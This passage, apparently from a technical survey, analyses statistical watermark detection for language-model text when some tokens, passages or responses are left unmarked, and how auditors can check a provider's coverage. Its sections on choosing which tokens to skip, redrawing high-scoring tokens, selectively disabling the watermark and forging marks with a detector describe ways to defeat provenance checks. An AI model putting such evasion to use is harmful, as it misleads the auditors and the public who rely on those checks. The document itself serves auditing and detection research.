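A provider that skips tokens at random could let the key and the context decide which tokens to skip. The detector could then recompute those decisions and leave the unmarked tokens out of the count. If the software uses fresh random numbers instead, nobody can reconstruct the decisions later. With repeated-context masking, the detector can reconstruct only some of them, because it can recognise a context that recurs within the text but not one that occurred earlier only in the prompt.

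For an entropy rule, Lattimore suggests using a smaller model to estimate which tokens were nearly certain and giving those tokens little or no weight. The weights depend only on the text, so the detector can simulate the weighted total for unwatermarked text and set its threshold from that. A poor estimate would reduce the test's power but not cause extra false positives.

### The limit for sparse marks

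When the detector cannot tell which tokens are marked, it has to test for a sparse mixture. Each token's score follows a known distribution μ₀ if the token is unmarked and a different distribution μ₁ if it is marked. The test must determine whether all the scores in a text come from μ₀ or a small share ε of them come from μ₁.

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for a Red-Green variant that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For each token, the key supplies a green list and a number ζ between 0 and 1. If ζ is at most the total probability of the green words, the software picks a green word; otherwise it picks a red one. In the earlier example, plums and figs are green and have a combined probability of 30 per cent, so the software picks one of them whenever ζ is 0.30 or less. A marked green fruit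 therefore always has a ζ of 0.30 or less, while an unmarked one can have any ζ between 0 and 1.

Let Δ be the total probability of the red words. A marked green token never has a ζ above 1 − Δ, which is easy to notice when Δ is 0.7, as in the fruit example, and hard when it is 0.01. There are two simple ways to look for this gap among m green tokens:

- A sum test adds up the values of ζ and rejects "no watermark" if the total is too low. The expected deviation is about 1.7εΔ√m standard deviations.
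- A count of the tokens with ζ above 1 − Δ should come out too small. For small Δ, the expected deviation is about ε√(mΔ) standard deviations.

Suppose Δ is 0.1 at every position and half the tokens are marked. For an expected deviation of four standard deviations, the sum test needs about 2,130 green tokens and the count test about 580. If only a quarter of the tokens are marked, both figures quadruple. The count test works better on predictable text, but it is no more robust than the sum test to a low share of marked tokens.

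Using the count requires knowing Δ, which changes at every token in real text. The likelihood-ratio test weighs each score by how much more likely it is under the mixture than under μ₀. This requires even more information, namely ε and the model's probabilities at every position. It is the most powerful test, so it serves as a benchmark for practical ones.

Xie and colleagues compare the tests for very long texts in which both quantities shrink as the text grows, with ε = m^(−p) and Δ = m^(−q). Putting these into the two deviations above gives powers of m, and a test works if its power is positive. The sum test works if q + p < 1/2. The likelihood-ratio test works if q + 2p < 1, which is a weaker requirement. If q + 2p > 1, no test can succeed: the probability of a false positive and the probability of a miss add up to 1 in the limit, as they would for a detector that ignored the text. (The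 paper's informal summary swaps the exponents and prints p + 2q, but its formal theorems and simulations use q + 2p.)

If the strength of each marked token's score is fixed, however strong it is, detection requires p to be at most 1/2. This means the number of marked tokens must grow at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 marked tokens in a text of 400 tokens, or 100 in a text of 10,000.

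### A test that searches for the best cut-off

Higher criticism, a statistic that Donoho and Jin proposed in 2004 for finding rare signals, allows the count to be used when Δ is unknown. It checks every possible cut-off and uses the one with the largest deviation. Xie and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever q + 2p < 1, even when ε and the model's probabilities are unknown.

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, extend the idea to Aaronson's watermark, which they call the Gumbel-max watermark. That scheme favours words with high keyed numbers, and a token's score Y is the keyed number of the chosen word. Scores for unmarked tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 10 per cent exceed 0.9. For a marked choice among four fruits with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance of a score above 0.9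 is 33 per cent. If one word has a probability of 99.7 per cent, that chance is 10.3 per cent, so the token gives almost no evidence of the watermark.

Aaronson's own detector adds up −ln(1 − Y) over all tokens, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. Li and colleagues replace the sum with a truncated goodness-of-fit test, Tr-GoF:

1. Convert each score into a p-value for that token, p_t = 1 − Y_t.
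2. For a cut-off r, compute F_n(r), the share of the n tokens with a p-value of at most r. In unmarked text this should be about r.
3. Where F_n(r) exceeds r, measure the surplus with a function K_s, in which s is a setting. For s = 2, it is (F_n(r) − r)² / (2r(1 − r)).
4. Take the largest value over all cut-offs above a small lower limit. This is the statistic S_n⁺(s). Reject "no watermark" if n·S_n⁺(s) exceeds a critical value, which simulations with evenly spread random numbers supply.

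Suppose 16 tokens in a 400-token text have p-values of at most 0.01, when four would be expected by chance. With s = 2, this surplus of 12 gives a value of 18.2. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same surplus (212 tokens when 200 would be expected) gives only 0.7. Tr-GoF can therefore detect a few strong scores that the noise in a sum would hide.

The lower limit in step 4 reduces false positives from tokens whose p-values are very small by chance. A single token with a p-value of one in 100,000 would produce a value of 124 on its own, and about one in 250 unmarked texts of this length contains such a token.

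The optimality result considers a text of length n in which the share of marked tokens, ε_n, is of order n^(−p) and Δ_n is of order n^(−q). Δ_n now means one minus the probability of the most likely word. If q + 2p < 1, the sum of Tr-GoF's Type I error rate (false positives) and Type II error rate (misses) tends to 0 for any s between −1 and 2. If q + 2p > 1, the sum of the two error rates tends to 1 for every test. Tests that add up token scores from an ordinary fixed score function, including Aaronson's, succeed only if q + p < 1/2.

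In a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.4, the most likely word has a probability of about 97.5 per cent. Ignoring constant factors, sum tests need about 40 per cent of the tokens to be marked, and Tr-GoF needs about 6 per cent. In simulations with q = 0.4, Tr-GoF's errors rose around p = 0.3, the theoretical boundary.

If ε and Δ stay constant as the text grows, both kinds of test eventually succeed. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for a given Δ, the probability of a miss with Tr-GoF falls at the best possible exponential rate when s is between 0 and 1. For small ε, that rate is proportional to ε², so the best possible test also needs about four times as much text when the marked share halves.

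The usual sum tests fall short because of the score they use. Lattimore replaces Aaronson's score with one that grows like 1/√(1 − Y) up to a cap that depends on the text length, which gives rare, very high scores more influence. When the model almost always prefers one word and gives its rival a constant small probability β, the new sum needs a text length of order 1/β, while Aaronson's detector needs roughly 1/β². When some tokens are unmarked, the same calculation leads to the boundary q + 2p = 1, which Tr-GoF also reaches.

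### What the adaptive tests gain in practice

The theorems describe very long texts, and at ordinary lengths the simple sum test often does better than higher criticism. Xie and colleagues tried both on answers of roughly 300 to 370 tokens from Phi-3-mini, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The sum test detected 95 to 100 per cent of unedited answers and higher criticism 91 to 99 per cent. After a tenth of the tokens were randomly replaced, the sum test detected 83 to 96 per cent and higher criticism 63 to 87 per cent. In their simulations, the sum test tended to do better up to about 1,000 tokens. One reason is that higher criticism relies on the largest of many deviations, which is occasionally very big by chance, so its threshold has to be high. Lattimore similarly reports that his new score did slightly worse than Aaronson's in brief tests on real language.

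Tr-GoF outperforms the existing sum tests when text is predictable, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues generated 400-token continuations of news text with OPT-1.3B. At a temperature of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the sum tests missed about 60 per cent of watermarked texts and the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every method missed about 1 per cent after 50 tokens. In a separate experiment with poems, Tr-GoF still detected the watermark after random substitution of up to 39.5 per cent of the tokens on average, compared with 38.0 per cent for Aaronson's sum.

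He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, compared Tr-GoF with seven older tests of the same type. They left out Red-Green schemes because a token there is either green or red, so any such test reduces to the green count. For the simplest Red-Green detector, then, an adaptive test offers no improvement. For two other watermarks at a temperature of 0.3, the detectors missed the following percentages of texts, averaged over three models:

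| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum test | Tr-GoF | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
| SynthID-Text | 400 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 10.4 |

Part of this advantage comes from repetition. At low temperatures a model repeats phrases, and every repeat of the same context and word produces the same score. The scores then cluster at a few values, which a goodness-of-fit test detects as a departure from μ₀. When He and colleagues removed the repeated scores, the goodness-of-fit tests performed about as well as the sum tests.

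This affects false positives because the scores of an unmarked text accumulate in the same way if it repeats itself. He and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about 1 per cent on human writing, which repeats itself less, so unmarked output from a repetitive model could trigger more false positives. Counting each combination of context and word only once, as Xie and colleagues do, avoids this problem but loses some statistical power.

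### Human edits do more damage than switching

Li and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, developed the mixture model for watermarked text that a person has edited. Their main assumption is that each token follows the watermark with probability ε and is otherwise drawn independently from the model's own probabilities. This idealises human editing, since people do not choose words that way and tend to change several neighbouring words at once. The assumption exactly describes software that skips tokens at random, so the theorems also apply to random switching, arguably better than they do to human editing.

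The experiments do not carry over as directly. In a scheme that derives its numbers from the last m tokens, changing one word spoils that word's score and those of the next m tokens, because the detector recomputes their numbers from the wrong context. When the software leaves a token unmarked, it still uses that token as context for the next ones. The detector uses the same context, so the later scores remain valid.

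If an editor replaces a share e of the tokens at random, a score survives only if the token and its m predecessors are all unchanged, which has a probability of (1 − e)^(m+1). Li and colleagues mostly used m = 5. With that context length, the 1/ε² rule gives:

| Tokens affected | Valid scores after editing | Text needed after editing | Valid scores after switching | Text needed after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
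| 5% | 74% | 1.9 times | 95% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 53% | 3.5 times | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 26% | 15 times | 80% | 1.6 times |

In one published result, at a temperature of 0.3 and a length of 400 tokens, replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms lowered detection by existing methods from 87.8 to 64.7 per cent. A rough calculation, assuming that all texts had equally strong watermarks and that m was 5, gives a similar drop, to about 60 per cent, because only 74 per cent of the scores would remain valid. The same calculation gives about 84 per cent when the watermark is switched off on 5 per cent of tokens. Published robustness results for random edits therefore overstate how much detection a provider loses by skipping the same share of tokens at random.

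### Choosing which tokens to skip

The comparison changes if the provider picks the tokens deliberately. Suppose that half of a 200-token text consists of nearly certain words, which are green 25 per cent of the time whether marked or not. The other half consists of open choices, which are green 75 per cent of the time when marked. The average green rate is 50 per cent, as in the first example. Leaving half of the tokens unmarked can then have very different results:

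| Tokens left unmarked | Expected green tokens | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.2 |
| The 100 nearly certain words | 100 | 8.2 |
| 100 tokens at random | 75 | 4.1 |
| The 100 open choices | 50 | 0 |

The marked share is 50 per cent in each of the last three rows. The second row corresponds to an entropy threshold, which does not weaken detection. If the detector could also identify and exclude the nearly certain words, its expected z would rise to 11.5. The last row would suit a provider that wanted to report a marked share of 50 per cent while making its text undetectable. A disclosed value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without information about the entropy of the unmarked tokens.

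A provider also holds the key, so it can compute each token's score and redraw the tokens that give the strongest evidence of a watermark. The closest experiments again come from research on editing, and they model a user who has obtained the key. When Li and colleagues replaced the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, detection fell from 87.8 to 30.2 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent after random synonym replacement.

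Some of that drop came from spoiled contexts, but removing the highest scores weakens the test even without them. In 400 unmarked tokens, the 20 highest values of −ln(1 − Y) average about 4, compared with 1 for all tokens. Replacing them with ordinary values lowers Aaronson's sum by about 60, or three standard deviations. A provider could therefore leave 95 per cent of tokens marked and still hide many texts from a sum test.

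He and colleagues come closer to switching because they overwrote the scores themselves and left the contexts alone. They replaced the highest 30 or 50 per cent of scores in 300-token texts with random draws from μ₀. At a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, the detectors missed these percentages of texts:

| Watermark | Scores overwritten | Best sum test | Tr-GoF | Kuiper's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
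| Gumbel-max | 30% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 38.0 | 34.7 | 14.6 |
| SynthID-Text | 30% | 16.6 | 14.8 | 0.1 |
| SynthID-Text | 50% | 94.5 | 83.8 | 0.1 |

Kuiper's test, an older goodness-of-fit test, seems almost unaffected by the loss of half the scores in SynthID-Text. He and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the overall distribution instead of a few extreme values. A less encouraging explanation is that overwriting the highest scores creates a shortage of high scores, which Kuiper's test also detects, whereas the sum tests and Tr-GoF detect only a surplus. Overwriting the highest half of the scores in an unmarked text of 300 tokens would leave about 225 scores below the usual median instead of 150, a difference of more than eight standard deviations, so Kuiper's test would flag the text even though it never had a watermark.

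A shortage of high scores would still be useful evidence that a provider had redrawn its highest-scoring tokens, because no writer without the key could produce such a shortage. In practice the shortage would be smaller than in the experiment, since a fresh draw often picks the same word, which keeps its high score.

Most switching rules would leave no shortage. Software that skips tokens at random or below an entropy threshold decides before the score is available, so the unmarked tokens have ordinary scores, both high and low. The text is then a true mixture of marked and unmarked tokens with a surplus of high scores, and the near-perfect results of Kuiper's test do not apply.

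## Keyed detection when whole passages or responses are unmarked

Keyed detection tolerates scattered gaps in the watermark because the text around them still carries it. A response generated entirely without the watermark has no watermarked text, so the detector flags it only at the false positive rate, no matter how long the response is or how good the test is.

A larger sample helps only if part of it is marked, such as a passage within a document or some of the responses in a batch.

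### Searching a document for a marked passage

Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains 150 marked tokens in a row, γ is 0.25, and half of the marked tokens are green. The green count for the whole document gives an expected z of 2.7, which is too low to flag. Counting only the marked passage gives an expected z of 7.1.

The location of the watermarked passage is unknown, so the detector has to search for it. In their 2024 reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this with WinMax, which computes z for every window of every length and keeps the highest value. A 1,000-token document has 500,500 windows, and a few will score highly by chance, so the threshold has to rise. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of windows.

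The next table applies that correction to exact binomial probabilities, with an overall false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. It gives the number of marked tokens at which each method finds roughly half of the documents:

| Document length | Windows | Marked tokens needed, whole document | Marked tokens in a row needed, best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,100 | 105 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 225 | 145 |
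| 10,000 | 50 million | 700 | 180 |

The Bonferroni correction outweighs the benefit of the search in short documents, but the search is far better in long ones because the passage length it needs grows only with the logarithm of the document's length. The correction is also too strict, since neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. A detector could find a lower valid threshold by running the same search on random sequences in which each token is green with probability γ.

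The search works best when the marked tokens are in one block. If the 1,000-token document contained ten separate marked passages of 30 tokens each, a window over one of them would have an expected z of only 3.2, compared with 5.5 for the whole document.

Trying every window is slow for long texts because the work grows with the square of the length. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* lists faster searches, including one by Aaronson that scales with the length to the power 1.5 and an online-learning method that scales only slightly faster than the length.

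### Finding where the watermark stops

WinMax returns the best window, but a document may switch between marked and unmarked text several times. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, look for the boundaries instead. Their method applies to Aaronson's watermark and to Fixed-Sampling:

1. Centre a window of about 20 tokens on each token in the text. Measure how well the window fits the best-matching stretch of the secret key sequence.
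2. Repeat the measurement with 99 freshly drawn key sequences to get a p-value for that position, as Kuditipudi and colleagues do for a whole text.
3. Consider a possible boundary and compare the p-values on its left with those on its right. They should be close to zero in marked text and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, with less weight for boundaries near the ends.
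4. Keep the boundary with the largest statistic. To judge whether it could be chance, shuffle the p-values in blocks of 20, drawn with replacement, and find the best boundary again. Do this 999 times.
5. Run steps 3 and 4 on many overlapping intervals of different lengths. Among the intervals with a significant boundary, accept the one from the shortest interval, discard every interval that contains it, and continue until none are left.

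The blocks in step 4 are necessary because neighbouring windows overlap, which makes their p-values similar even in unmarked text.

The method corrects for two of its three searches. Step 2 searches for the best-matching stretch under each fresh key, as it does under the real key, and step 4 searches for the best boundary in each reshuffled sequence of p-values, as it does in the original sequence. In step 5, Li and colleagues apply a threshold to each interval's p-value but do not correct for the number of intervals. A text of 500 tokens has roughly 2,500 intervals if those in each layer are about 0.7 times as long as those in the layer before. A Bonferroni correction at the 5 per cent level would then require about 50,000 reshuffles instead of 999. Many of the intervals overlap or are too short to matter, so the procedure should produce far fewer false boundaries than 2,500 independent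 tests would, but it does not guarantee any particular rate.

Li and colleagues also give more weight to surprising tokens. For Aaronson's watermark, a token that the model gave probability p gets the weight (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 10 per cent and 0.003 when p is 99.7 per cent. The detector therefore needs a copy of the model as well as the key. It does not need the prompt, because the preceding text is a good enough substitute except at the beginning.

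The experiments tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 100 repetitions per setting. In one setting, the software generated 500 tokens but drew tokens 201 to 300 from the model's own probabilities, without the watermark. The paper describes this as an attack by a user, but a provider would do the same to switch off the watermark in the middle of a response.

The results use the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of tokens that the estimated boundaries sort correctly into the same segment or different ones. In a text of 500 tokens with one boundary, placing it ten tokens away from its true position lowers the index from 1 to about 0.96. When Li and colleagues varied the window length, the index was:

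| Window length | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A very short window contains too little evidence, and a very long one blurs the boundary because it reaches into the next segment. The weighted version did better than the unweighted one in every setting. It also did better than Tr-GoF and the test by Xie and colleagues, which the researchers had to adapt because neither was designed to find boundaries. In two settings, both adapted tests did worse than a method that ignores the watermark and looks for sentences a human probably wrote.

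*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) objects that methods of this kind treat the two ends of a marked passage as unrelated boundaries. Its algorithm, WISER, searches for whole intervals instead.

Scattered single tokens are much harder to locate than passages. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) tests every token separately and distinguishes three aims: detecting that a text contains a watermark, discovering some of the marked tokens, and classifying all of them. Earlier statistical work on rare signals showed that a signal can be detectable even when no method can locate its individual parts.

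### Estimating how much of a text is marked

An auditor may only want to know how much is marked, which is easier than finding out where. For Aaronson's watermark, *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* gives the distribution of a marked token's score Y, from which a simple estimate follows. The probability that Y is at most r is

Σ p(w) r^(1/p(w)),

where the sum runs over all words w that the model might choose. For an unmarked token the probability is simply r. With the four fruits at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, a marked choice has a score of 0.1 or less only 0.14 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an unmarked one. Nearly all the very low scores therefore come from unmarked tokens. If 5.1 per cent of the scores in a text are at most 0.1, about 51 per cent of the tokens are unmarked. With 10,000 tokens, the standard error is about two percentage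 points.

Predictable words distort this estimate. When one word has a probability of 99.7 per cent, a marked token has a 9.9 per cent chance of scoring 0.1 or less, almost the same as an unmarked one. A fully marked text in which half the words are nearly certain would therefore appear half unmarked.

The paper assumes that the provider watermarks every token the model generates and that a person wrote or edited any unmarked text. It suggests, for example, that a rule might limit machine-generated text to 10 per cent of a legal brief. If the provider selectively disables the watermark, the watermarked share of a text no longer matches the machine-generated share. A brief that a model wrote entirely, with the watermark off for 90 per cent of the text, would appear to meet the limit. From the document alone, nobody can distinguish a passage that the provider left unmarked from one that a person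 wrote. An auditor who collects responses directly from the service does not have this problem, because the model wrote all of them.

### Pooling responses or testing them one by one

Suppose the auditor collects M responses and the detector returns a z-score for each. One option is to pool them into a single score,

z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M) / √M.

If a share ε of the M responses is marked and marked responses have an average z of μ, the expected pooled score is εμ√M. Unmarked responses add noise to the sum without raising its expected value. The other option is to test each response separately and raise the threshold to allow for M tests.

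Whether it is better to pool the scores or test each response separately depends on how strong the evidence is in a single marked response. In the earlier example, a marked response of 200 tokens had an expected z of about 8. A response of 75 tokens in which only 30 per cent are green, against 25 per cent by chance, has an expected z of 1. The table compares the two options for 100 responses. To keep the chance of a false positive over the whole batch at 1 per cent, the threshold is 2.33 for the pooled score and 3.72 for each separate score.

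| Marked responses out of 100 | Average z of a marked response | Expected pooled z | Power when pooled | Power when tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 6% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | Over 99% | 16% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9% | 4% |

Testing each response separately can detect a single long watermarked response, but pooling its score with those of 99 unmarked responses hides it. Pooling works better when responses are short or predictable. Hardly any of these are convincing alone, but 50 watermarked ones together give a pooled z of 5. If only ten of the 50 are watermarked, neither method works, and the auditor would need about 25 times as many responses, with the same share watermarked, to get back to a pooled z of 5.

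An auditor who does not know which case applies can run both tests, each at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The thresholds rise only to 2.58 and 3.89, so the combined test loses very little power. Higher criticism, applied to the 100 p-values instead of to single tokens, can also cover both cases.

Pooling assumes that the scores are independent, but responses to similar prompts often share phrases. Removing duplicates, as is done for repetition within a single text, also works here if the detector does it across the whole batch.

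### Testing without holding the key

All of these methods require the watermark key, which the provider normally keeps. An outside auditor could use the provider's detection service, but would have to show the provider the texts and trust its answers. Two systems published in 2026 reduce this dependence on the provider.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, designed a Red-Green watermark whose results an auditor can verify. The provider first publishes a signed record, which contains a public key matching the secret watermark key, the exact statistical test, and a description of the outputs that it promises to mark. Detection then works as follows:

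1. The auditor lists every distinct combination of context and token in the text, converts each one into an element h of a mathematical group, and raises it to a random secret power r. This disguises it.
2. The provider raises each disguised value to the power s, its secret key, and returns the results with a proof that it used the same s as in the published record.
3. The auditor checks the proof and removes r, which leaves hˢ. A hash of this value determines whether the token is green.
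4. The auditor counts the green tokens and calculates the p-value.

The provider never sees the text. It can refuse to answer, but it cannot falsify the result. Anyone who later receives the text, the record and the auditor's notes can repeat the check without the provider's help. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the test detected 93.6 per cent of marked 100-token texts and 99.4 per cent of marked 200-token texts. It wrongly flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts. Detection took 62 milliseconds of computing for a 500-token text, and the data exchanged was about 13.5 times the size of the text.

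A positive result still depends on two assumptions. The provider must use the key only in the service it described, and the author of the text must not have used the detector to write it. Luan and colleagues show that forging a watermark with the detector is easy. At each step, a program queries the detector for the colours of up to two likely next words and picks the first green one. All 1,000 texts produced this way tested positive, with an average of 1.5 queries per token and little loss of fluency. Such forgery matters when someone presents a text as evidence, but not when an auditor collects the responses personally.

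*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents TTP-Detect, a system that tests for a watermark without using the key. The provider must let an accredited auditor switch the watermark on and off. For each text, the auditor uses the first 50 tokens as a prompt and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. The auditor also trains a small language model on thousands of similar pairs, and this model converts the texts into lists of numbers. TTP-Detect then measures whether the text is closer to the marked or the unmarked examples, compares how predictable the wording is, and combines the measurements into one score.

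TTP-Detect's accuracy depends heavily on the watermark. Given one marked and one unmarked text, it ranked the marked one higher at least 99 per cent of the time for a standard Red-Green scheme, 90 to 96 per cent for SynthID-Text, and 83 to 92 per cent for another scheme that preserves the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has less to measure when a watermark causes little distortion.

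| | VOW | TTP-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider supplies | Keyed calculations on disguised inputs | Responses with the watermark on and off |
| What the auditor can check | That the result follows from the text and the published key | That the text resembles the "on" responses more than the "off" ones |
| What the auditor must trust | That only the declared service uses the key | That the switch applies the same watermark customers receive and changes nothing else |
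| Suitable watermarks | Red-Green only | Any, with varying accuracy |

The last trust assumption is a serious weakness if the provider disables the watermark selectively. A provider could mark every response that the auditor requests with the switch on, but only half of its customers' responses. TTP-Detect would then work perfectly on the reference texts but would not reveal the difference. If the provider also left half of the "on" responses unmarked, about eight of the 16 examples labelled as marked would actually be unmarked. Wang and colleagues did not test that case.

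### Presence is not coverage

Finding a watermark in a batch of responses shows only that some of them are marked. A pooled z of 5 from 100 responses could mean that half of them carry a watermark with an average z of 1, or that all of them carry one with an average of 0.5. The more unmarked text a test can tolerate, the less we can infer from a positive result about how much of the output is marked. VOW has the same limit, and Luan and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether a provider marks everything it promised to mark. Answering that question requires a sample of the outputs the promise covers.

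To check coverage, the auditor looks for responses without the watermark. If a provider leaves a share u of responses unmarked at random, the probability that n checks miss all of them is (1 − u)ⁿ. With 1 per cent unmarked and 300 checks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. About 3/u checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unmarked response, so if one response in 1,000 is unmarked, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. To show that the unmarked share is zero, the auditor would have to check every response.

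This calculation assumes a perfect detector. VOW missed 0.6 per cent of marked texts with 200 tokens, so 300 responses from a provider that marks everything would produce 1.8 negative results on average. With 1 per cent of responses unmarked, the average would be 4.8. If the auditor accuses a provider only after five negatives, an honest provider has about a 4 per cent chance of being accused, but the auditor catches the dishonest one only about half the time. Raising the chance of catching it back to 95 per cent takes about 1,250 responses. The auditor must also know the miss rate for the kind of text in the sample. If it were 1.6 per cent instead of 0.6, an honest provider would produce as many negatives on average as the dishonest one.

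Missing watermarks are easier to detect in longer responses. If marked responses have an average z of 8, the auditor can set a separate, lower cut-off of 2 and treat only scores below it as evidence of a missing watermark. About 98 per cent of unmarked responses score below 2, and marked ones almost never do unless their wording is unusually predictable. If the average z is 1, no cut-off can separate the two groups. The auditor would have to detect a 1 per cent fall in the average score, which requires about 108,000 responses and an extremely precise estimate of the expected average.

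TTP-Detect is not accurate enough with SynthID-Text to identify a few unmarked responses. In the published experiments it missed 9 to 14 per cent of marked texts, so it would miss 27 to 42 of 300 marked responses. A tester could not distinguish these from the three responses that a provider had really left unmarked.

None of these sample sizes helps if the sample cannot include the unmarked responses. If the unmarked 1 per cent all goes to one large business customer, an auditor with an ordinary account would miss it with probability 1, not 0.05, after any number of checks. An auditor who requests only essays would likewise miss a watermark that is off for programming questions. Checking five kinds of task on four kinds of account at 300 responses each would take 6,000 responses, and the provider could still turn the watermark off based on a distinction the auditor had not considered.

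A random sample from the provider's own records would cover every customer and topic, but the auditor would have to trust that the records were complete. Customers could instead test the responses they have received. VOW would let them do this without revealing the text to the provider, so a business could check confidential documents and publish only the results. The customers who volunteered would not be a random sample, though, and the test would work only on responses they had left largely unedited.
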